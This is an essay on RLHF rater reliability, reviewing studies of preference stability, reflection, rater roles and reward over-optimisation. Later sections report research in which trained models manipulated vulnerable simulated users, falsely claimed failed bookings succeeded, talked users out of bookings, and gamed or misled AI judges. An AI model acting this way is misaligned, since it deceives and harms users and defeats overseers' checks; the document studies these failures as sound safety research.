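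Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this on the standard RLHF task. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On half the trials, they then had to explain their choice with only one reply on the page. This was usually the reply they had picked, but on four trials per worker it was the one they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Workers raised no objection in their explanations for 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had picked an account of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

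It would be easy to conclude that these workers had no real preferences, but their explanations suggest otherwise.

| What the worker's explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply on the page, which the worker had rejected | 21% |
| The reply the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

In about a third of the swaps, workers described the merits of the reply they had originally picked. They seem to have remembered it and barely looked at the page. Only a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong reply. (Language models sorted the explanations, and the results were then checked by hand.)

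The swap also came after the choice, so it can't show that the choice was arbitrary. Testing that would mean asking the same workers about the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future research. Ordinary RLHF records the choice without asking for an explanation, so this kind of confusion would not affect its data.

The result matters more for methods that ask raters to explain themselves, such as exchanging notes or reflecting in conversation with an AI. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason led to the rating, and defending a choice may create a preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

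### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings by how much they reveal about the rater's values. They searched a public dataset for cases where the same person scored an identical reply more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: she has no preference but has to answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
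| Constructed preference: she builds one from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact: she misreads the task, or the task is faulty | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference, here one that is still unsettled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

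The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions don't show how common each kind is in ratings generally, because the researchers picked cases where the scores conflicted. They also had to infer the kind of response from the content and the scores, without asking the raters what they had been thinking.

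The distinction is still useful, because more reflection helps with some of these problems and not others. Someone judging the answer about Kanye West could think about whether she values balance or directness more. She is unlikely to discover a preference by thinking about "Hi there!" for ten minutes, so it would be better to let her say she has none.

In the researchers' best-known result, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" here meant that a rater's scores varied a lot within one topic, such as privacy, compared with how much her scores varied in general, not that she gave different answers to the same question. A rater who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous can therefore count as inconsistent, though she may have thought harder than someone who condemns them all.

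An appendix gives another reason for caution. Compared with using all the raters, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. In judging harm, the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher on average. The choice of raters therefore matters, but these results don't show that the less consistent half had no real opinions.

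### The same question on different days

A more direct test is to ask people again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Each dilemma involved sacrificing one person to save five. People changed 49% of their ratings on a seven-point scale, though only 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

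Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions far more often. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people saw six of the choices twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy choices and 86 to 88% of the time on the three hard ones.

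In 20 coin tosses, the more common side comes up about 59% of the time on average, so even the hard choices reflected something about the person. But two ratings from the same person conflict more often than a single rating departs from her usual answer. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and her answers are independent, two of them will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

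In this study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Asking raters whether they are sure may catch misclicks, but it doesn't show whether they would answer differently on another day.

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Models trained on some of a person's choices predicted the rest less accurately when that person's answers were less stable, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

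The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to eight facts about the patients, such as how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. Some people relied on fewer of these facts as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone and would need to ask people for their reasons.

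None of these studies was designed to give people new information or a discussion between sessions, so they measure how repeatable ordinary answers are. A rater can give the same answer every time and still be swayed by the same flattery each time. Someone who wavers may settle on one answer after thinking it through, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see no problem when people change their minds for good reasons. A small set of repeated questions is mainly useful to a developer for finding the cases where a single rating isn't enough.

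### What would a fully informed person want?

Philosophers have a similar problem in explaining what is good for a person. The simplest theory is that something is good for her if she wants it, but she may want a drug because she doesn't know what it will do to her. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a person's rational desires are the ones that would survive her thinking about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly.

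Peter Railton refined this idea in 1986, and Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* why it needed refining. Suppose a labourer's fully informed self has learned advanced mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self would want a hard theorem to work on, but this hardly shows that having one would be good for the labourer. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual situation.

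These theories concern a person's own good, while raters often judge what would help somebody else. But the standard in the theories, like reflective judgment, is what an actual person would judge under better conditions. Three objections to the theories are therefore relevant here.

David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how someone presents them. A table of accident statistics and a film of one accident may describe the same danger. Brandt's test has no single result until someone chooses the presentation, and the facts don't determine that choice.

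Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, a judge would have to know what each is like from the inside. The writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes the resulting dilemma. If the judge lives the lives one after another, her memories of the first keep her from experiencing the second as a newcomer would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may conflict, and she needs a way to choose between them.

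Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may not care what her informed self wants, because that self may have feelings she lacks. Rosati also argued that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference for either. Norlin (1995) summarises both arguments in a review.

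Norlin replies that these arguments apply only to theories that demand complete information. A theory that asks what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might avoid these objections. Raters need even less information. Deciding which of two replies explains a tax form better, for example, doesn't require living several lives. A smaller version of the problem remains, because the order and form in which raters learn even a few facts may affect their judgments.

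### One rater and two fair briefings

In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot about her father, who has dementia and keeps asking where his wife is. His wife died four years ago. Reply A advises telling him the truth gently. Reply B advises comforting him and changing the subject.

Before choosing, the rater reads two documents. One is an interview with a man recently diagnosed with dementia, who asks his family never to deceive him. The other is a nurse's account of a patient who grieves again every time she hears that her husband is dead. Both are accurate and about equally long.

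If the rater reads the interview first, she thinks the question is about keeping faith with the father. The nurse's account then seems like a reason to break the news more gently, and she picks A. If she reads the nurse's account first, she thinks the question is about sparing him pain. The man in the interview then seems to speak for someone at an earlier stage of the illness, and she picks B. Either way, she has read everything and can defend her answer. She can't start again in the other order, because she has already read the documents.

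A simple model shows when reading order matters. Suppose a rater counts the reasons for the side she reads second at half their strength, because she already sees the question in terms of the first side.

| Strength of the reasons | Reads the case for A first | Reads the case for B first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for A, 3 for B | Prefers A by 1.5 | Prefers B by 1.5 |
| 5 for A, 3 for B | Prefers A by 3.5 | Prefers B by 0.5 |
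| 8 for A, 3 for B | Prefers A by 6.5 | Prefers A by 1 |

In this model, the order matters unless one side is more than twice as strong as the other. Halving the second side's strength is often a plain mistake that a careful rater wouldn't make, and a second reading or a warning might help. But in the dementia example, the weight the rater gives each document depends on what she thinks the question is about, and no further fact shows that it is about honesty rather than comfort.

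Shemmer's example of a religious conversion has the same structure. A man's informed self converts, but another equally informed version of him might not, because the information permits conversion without requiring it. Shemmer argues that the convert's wish for his actual self to convert too isn't enough to make conversion reasonable for the actual self.

Group discussion could add further paths, and so could an AI model that chooses what the rater reads.

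### When different endpoints do no harm

For many ratings, it doesn't matter that some questions have several reflective answers. People gave nearly the same answer every time to the easy kidney choices, and most fair briefings probably wouldn't change those answers. Training requires only a judgment of which reply is better, so raters can reach the same verdict in different ways and with different degrees of confidence.

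Other changes of mind simply correct a factual mistake. The estate agent had thought a repealed workplace policy was still in force. She would withdraw her approval of the chatbot's answer whether she learned of the repeal first or last.

To tell corrections from mere changes, Shemmer suggests that an informed self should give only advice it could justify to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. News of the repeal passes this test easily, while the conversion does not. Because people can produce justifications for choices they never made, Wu's experiment suggests that somebody else should judge whether the reason is a good one.

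gwern offers a more general reply to Sobel, whose argument seems to require a judge who never errs. Every practical way of making moral judgments sometimes errs, so this may be too much to ask. The reply works well against worries about imperfect memory or missing information. It works less well for the dementia case, because to call one of the rater's two answers an error, one would need to know which answer was right.

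For such cases, it may be better to report a range. In a comment on gwern's post, a reader argues that a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may not be comparable. A developer could treat two replies the same way and record that careful raters disagree about which is better.

To find these cases, she could randomly assign raters to different briefings. Suppose 70% prefer reply A when they read the interview first, and 45% when they read the nurse's account first. Then at least 25% of raters would have chosen differently with the other briefing. About 60 raters per group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but she couldn't tell which raters would have changed.

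Averaging the two groups would hide the problem. The average is 57.5% in favour of A, which gives a reward gap of about 0.3. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, a model that originally gave each reply half the time would give A about 95% of the time after training at strength β = 10. The developer could instead leave such pairs out of training, or add a third reply that explains both considerations and lets the daughter decide, and see whether raters prefer it after either briefing.

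### Why improve a rater's judgment at all?

David Enoch raised a different worry in 2005, in a passage that another comment on gwern's post quotes. People replace a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not make the watch wrong. Similarly, there is an obvious reason to improve a rater's judgment if it tracks some independent fact, but if her approval itself makes a reply good, it is harder to see why her informed approval should count for more.

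On checkable tasks, the reason for reflection is clear, since it should make ratings more accurate. On evaluative tasks, the best reason is probably that raters have standards of their own that a snap rating can fail to apply. The reader who withdrew her praise for a poem after seeing its closing image in nine others already cared about originality, but hadn't known that the poem lacked it. This reason justifies helping raters apply their own standards, but not steering them towards different ones.

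### Whose judgment is the rating supposed to express?

How much a rater's own standards should count depends on why the developer is asking her. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which often get mixed up in practice.

Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide themselves. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences". They favoured applicants who agreed with them on at least 75% of test cases, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When raters have this role, the designers' reflective judgment is the one that matters, so the designers should do the hard thinking first and then give raters guidelines and worked examples. If a rater reflects for an hour and comes to disagree with the designers, her rating becomes less useful for this purpose,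 however good her reasons are.

Raters may instead provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the developer should choose people who know about medicine, give them the relevant documents, and judge the procedure by whether it makes them more accurate. But if the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, reflection can make raters less representative, because people who have spent an hour reading about the history of a word may no longer react as most people would. Briefing them makes sense only if the developer wants the public's considered view, as in a deliberative poll.

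Finally, raters may have *authority* to decide, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne argues that a lone rater lacks this authority, but that a random or representative group can have it if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Its members need a briefing that people on different sides accept as fair, and a chance to ask for information that the developer left out. Removing members because they disagree with the designers, or with each other, would defeat the purpose.

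The roles also call for different responses when two fair briefings lead to different ratings.

| Role of the raters | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Ask the designers to decide and add the case to the guidelines |
| Evidence about a fact | Look for the error, since both answers can't be right |
| Evidence about public opinion | Report how opinion differs between the briefings |
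| Authority to decide | Randomise the briefings and let the group vote under rules set in advance |

In the last row, the vote is a fair way to settle the matter, but it doesn't reveal a view the group already held.

Coyne argues that raters can't consistently be treated as both an extension of the designers and an independent authority, because screening them for agreement with the designers removes their independence. Raters' judgments can serve as evidence and also carry authority, as a jury's do. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for different qualities. The designers could decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, experts could check its medical claims, and a representative group could decide whether it should take a stance on a politically charged question.

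Raters also need to know which role they are in. InstructGPT's raters were asked to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, their own views or those of the public. Ghafouri and colleagues add that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of these raters could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret it differently. More time could even make their ratings diverge further, because each would be improving their answer to a different question.

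## Does training on considered ratings only move the exploitation?

Training on better ratings can reduce exploitation or only move it. The outcome depends mainly on whether some bad reply still gets a higher rating than the best honest one, and on whether training goes far enough to find the bad reply.

The pessimistic view is that a model will always find whatever weakness the better ratings still have. The argument for this kind of displacement has three premises and a conclusion:

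1. Every rating process that a developer can afford gives some bad replies higher scores than they deserve.
2. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the process has a weakness.
3. When a better process stops rewarding one kind of bad reply, another kind still outscores the best honest reply, and training finds it.
4. Therefore, better ratings change how a model exploits its raters, but not whether it does.

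The first premise is hard to deny, since users can miss a harm completely and a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead a careful reader. The second describes how RLHF works. The third is doubtful, because a bad reply can get a higher score than it deserves and still score lower than an honest one.

### An example with three replies

In this invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a café. An honest reply goes through the risks, and a flattering one praises her plan. A slanted one makes only true statements, but it describes cafés that succeeded and leaves out those that failed. The table gives each reply's true value to her, from 0 to 10, and the ratings it gets.

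| Reply | True value | Snap rating | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Flattering | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Slanted | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The considered rater has had time to see through the flattery, but she doesn't know about the failed cafés. Her ratings differ from the true value by 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.3 for the snap ratings. Yet if a developer always picked the highest-rated reply, snap ratings would lead him to the flattering one and considered ratings to the slanted one, which is worse.

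Training usually shifts a model's replies more gradually. Suppose that before training the model gives the honest reply 80% of the time, the flattering one 15% and the slanted one 5%. The next table shows the average true value of its replies after training, calculated with the ideal formula for RLHF. In the last column, the considered rating of the slanted reply is 6 instead of 8, perhaps because someone told the rater about a few of the failures.

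| Training strength β | Snap ratings | Considered ratings | Considered ratings, slanted reply at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

With the original considered ratings, training first helps by removing the flattery, then does harm as the slanted reply takes over. The result is still better than with snap ratings until β reaches about 4. In the last column, more training always helps because the slanted reply's rating, though still four points too high, is below the honest reply's 7.

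*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that an imperfect score doesn't have to lead to a decline, since an error that is the same for every reply leaves their order unchanged. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares scores that reverse the order of the best outputs with scores that reverse the order of the worst, and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at the top. Raters can therefore become much more accurate on average without making training much safer, if they improve mostly on replies that would never have ranked highest.

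*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output can still slow training even if it scores below the best output. If it scores above the model's current average, the model may get stuck producing it for a while.

### When the conversation changes the rater

The replies in the café example have a fixed true value. But a conversation can also change what a person wants, and then her earlier and later selves may disagree about whether it was good. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind:

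R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives when the AI takes action a in situation s and the new situation is s′. θ covers anything that affects her judgment, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model also specifies how likely each action is to change θ. To score a whole course of events, a developer has to choose which θ counts. With H steps numbered from 0, three obvious choices are

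initial preferences: Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

moment-to-moment preferences: Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

final preferences: Σ_t R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

In their main example, an AI system can at each step either show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially doesn't want to see it and scores it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores more of it at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old views. The table shows the scores for three steps of conspiracy content, assuming doing nothing scores 0.

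| Preferences that count | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Moment-to-moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Final | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if we judge it by his initial preferences. Converting him is worthwhile from the third step if we use his moment-to-moment preferences. It is worthwhile immediately if we use his final preferences, because the converted Bob approves of having been converted.

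A hindsight rating resembles the last row, since the conversation has changed the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues call final preferences "carte blanche" for influence and see standard RLHF as similar, because people compare replies after reading them. Waiting longer for the rating gives the influence more time to take effect.

However, waiting also gives raters time to learn the facts. In the shopping experiment, hindsight worked because the customer learned whether her television had 8K resolution, whatever the chatbot had led her to believe. Bob learns nothing comparable, so his case is a warning about opinions that later events don't correct, such as a false belief that a user still holds when she rates the conversation.

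Using initial preferences instead can lock people into their present views. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are bad. If the system were teaching Bob the piano, which he hated at first and later loved, most people would favor his later preferences.

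Looking further ahead can help or hurt. Clickbait pleases people at first but erodes their trust, so it scores worse over a longer period. But conspiracy content becomes worthwhile by Bob's moment-to-moment preferences only over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second result for a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, causing the change is the best policy over a long enough period.

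They examined eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each.

| What the AI is trained to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Keeps people from changing their minds, or pushes someone who dreams of being a poet into a life he then hates |
| Moment-to-moment preferences | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final preferences | Rewards any change that wins approval by the end |
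| The preferences people would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Moment-to-moment preferences, with no influence on them allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Preferences at the next step only | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One state of mind chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
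| No possible state of mind may find the result worse than having no AI | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Reflective judgment belongs in the second-to-last row. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with that objective if the choice leads to good behaviour, but they think such a choice is hard to make in complex cases. Their examples are very simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

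### Users who are easier to win over

Some users are more easily swayed than others, and a model may be able to identify them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, users talked to the chatbot about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them were vulnerable, meaning they would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Each user's background hinted at their character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It treated vulnerable users about as badly when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share.

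A simple calculation shows why they remain a target. Suppose that a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and that of every 100 users, 98 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Gives 98 users sound advice and encourages the other two | 1.00 |

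If better ratings protected one of the two vulnerable users, giving everyone sound advice would score 0.98, but exploiting only the other vulnerable user would still score 1.00. So raters can become more reliable on average while the incentive to exploit the most vulnerable ones remains.

When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour, and the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in these conversations.

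Williams and colleagues also saw exploitation clearly move from one form to another. In another set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. Training on their ratings taught the model to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

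Hindsight ratings might well have the same effect as the filter. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will mark the chatbot down, but one whom the chatbot persuaded to stay at home may believe she changed her own mind, and so have no reason to complain.

The users were simulated, partly because running the experiment on real people would be unethical, and the booking tool was designed to fail. The results therefore don't show how often this happens in practice. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

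Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Using a separate panel therefore guards against tricks tailored to individuals, which the model can still learn when users rate their own conversations, even in hindsight. The protection is weaker if panel members chat with the model before rating it, since they may reveal something about themselves.

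### Can exploitation shrink instead of moving?

The booking experiment shows that displacement can happen, but not that the new exploitation is always as common or as harmful as the old. Some forms of exploitation stop working completely. For example, a chatbot gains nothing by inventing a feature if the rating depends on a product list that it cannot change.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured what happens when the judge improves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions in medicine and science, with either a weak AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b) marking each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question. At regular intervals, a separate panel of three models checked the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, and the researchers measured how many of these credits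 all three rejected. The panel also compared the overall quality of the answers before and after training, without the rubric.

| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Fall in overall quality, medicine (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.26 | 0.95 |
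| Fall in overall quality, science (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.65 | 0.31 |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Exploitation mostly shrank with the stronger judge, since a move from one weakness to another should have changed the proportions.

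But the stronger judge could not correct for what the rubric left out, so answers still got worse overall, though by less than with the weaker judge. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, and the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers covered more but were longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

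The judges were AIs, so human raters may behave differently, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. Still, the results suggest that a developer needs both careful raters and a good description of what to look for, because giving raters more time to apply an incomplete checklist won't fill its gaps.

### How far can training go before it does harm?

Even if a bad reply has the highest score, training may stop before the model finds it. The classic study of this question is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the small ones while tracking the true score. When a model drew several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the true score followed the formula

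R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

Here d measures how far the resulting behaviour is from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The true score rises to a²/(4b) at d = a/(2b), then falls. Larger reward models and more data both gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation.

Suppose a = 1 and a better reward model lowers b from 0.25 to 0.2. The peak then moves from d = 2 to d = 2.5, and its height rises from 1 to 1.25. In this method, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n when the model draws n replies, so this modest improvement in accuracy allows about 1,400 draws instead of 150 before further optimisation does harm.

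Random errors alone should not cause a decline in true value. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the true value plus independent noise, and the value and noise each follow a bell curve, then choosing higher scores still raises the true value on average. If the noise varies as much as the true value, half of the apparent gain is real. A decline therefore points to unusual noise or to errors tied to particular kinds of reply, such as slanted ones. Considered ratings delay or prevent the decline only if they reduce those errors.

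More ratings help less than one might expect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest true gain a developer can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may take the model from its original behaviour (d² in the earlier formula). If K is much smaller than ln M, training stops too early to make full use of the ratings, and if it is much larger, the model risks over-optimisation. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, the predicted growth with M fitted the results well, even when random errors changed a third of the labels.

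Suppose a developer can collect either 2,000 slow ratings or 100,000 quick ones. The logarithms of these numbers are 7.6 and 11.5, and the square root of their ratio is 1.23, so if both kinds were equally accurate, the quick ones would allow only a 23% larger gain. Aouad and colleagues assume that errors are random, but a bias that quick raters share could easily cancel such a small advantage. They have not yet tested the formula with human raters or in full training runs.

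A judge that thinks for longer can also postpone the visible decline without preventing exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small AI judges to imitate a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score well with the small judges. Among judges that scored replies immediately, larger ones delayed the decline and raised the peak. Every model still ended up scoring well with its own judge and badly with gpt-oss-120b.

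Models trained with judges that had learned to reason before scoring also scored highly with the large judge, but the most successful of these models had learned to mislead both judges, as the researchers found when they read its replies. That model also won about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. On the original test set, the small judges that reasoned had agreed with the large judge only slightly more often than those that didn't, so that test didn't show how differently they would behave in training.

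These models' scores with the large judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that they had found the trick by then. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic judges, reports results for biases planted in a judge on purpose, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps, taking longer with those less closely tied to the task, and never exploited the other two. Stopping training early can therefore keep a model from discovering some of a judge's weaknesses, but the developer also gives up any real improvement that more training would have brought.

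Changing the target during training can make exploitation harder. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model to answer medical questions and had a stronger judge check its progress. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The researchers then left out a random 30 to 50% of the grading criteria at each step, so that no single trick raised the score every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in the best case. Scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply.

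Fresh human ratings also slow the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining brings a smaller gain than the last.

### Measuring displacement on checkable tasks

When a task has known answers, a developer can see exploitation directly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a score that only approximated correctness. The score rose during training, but accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got right only four that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

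A developer could test whether considered ratings reduce exploitation or only move it by training two copies of one model with the same method, one on snap ratings and the other on considered ratings. She would keep the answer key out of training, use it to identify the wrong answers that raters approved, and group those answers by what misled the raters. The figures below are invented, and each percentage is a share of all the model's answers.

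| Wrong answers that raters approved | Snap ratings | Considered ratings, mostly moved | Considered ratings, mostly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by flattery | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Misled by slanted facts | 3% | 18% | 5% |
| Total | 23% | 20% | 7% |

In both cases, considered ratings cut exploitation through flattery by 18 points. Exploitation through slanted facts grows by 15 points in the first case, offsetting 83% of that reduction, and by 2 points in the second, offsetting 11%. The developer should repeat the measurement at several stages of training, because a form of exploitation that seems absent early on may appear later.

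Planting biases in an AI judge allows a stricter test. A developer could give the judge one bias towards flattery and another towards slanted facts, then remove the first and see whether a model trained on the judge's ratings exploits the second sooner or more often. Unlike with human raters, the developer would know exactly which weaknesses existed.

An average can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The developer should therefore report results separately for groups of users who may be easier to sway. It should also test the model on conversations like those used in training, because standard benchmarks may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

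### Measuring it when success is a matter of judgment

There is no correct answer to check a poem's rating against, but a panel that takes more time can partly substitute for one. For example, a developer might train a model on ratings from readers who have ten minutes with each poem. Every few weeks, other readers could spend an afternoon with ten of the model's poems, discuss them and then rate each one. If the training ratings rise while the panel's fall, the model has probably learned to win approval that readers would withdraw after more thought. The panel's ratings have to stay out of training, or the model may learn to exploit the panel too.

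A panel may share weaknesses with the raters it is checking, so it helps to compare procedures that are likely to fail in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues found the gaps in their rubrics by asking the same judges for an opinion without the rubric. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a different AI judge that compared replies in pairs missed the deception, but people noticed it when they read the replies. At least one procedure should therefore have people look at the outputs.

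Bob's case suggests also asking people who have not been through the conversation. A developer could record what users want before they talk to the chatbot, ask them again a month later, and show some of the conversations to outsiders. If the users' earlier wishes, their later ratings and the outsiders all favour what the chatbot did, exploitation is unlikely, because the chatbot could not have influenced the earlier wishes or the outsiders' general outlook. If only the later ratings are favourable, the users may have been manipulated or learned something. The developer could then ask them what changed their minds and see whether their reasons persuade anyone who hasn't used the chatbot.
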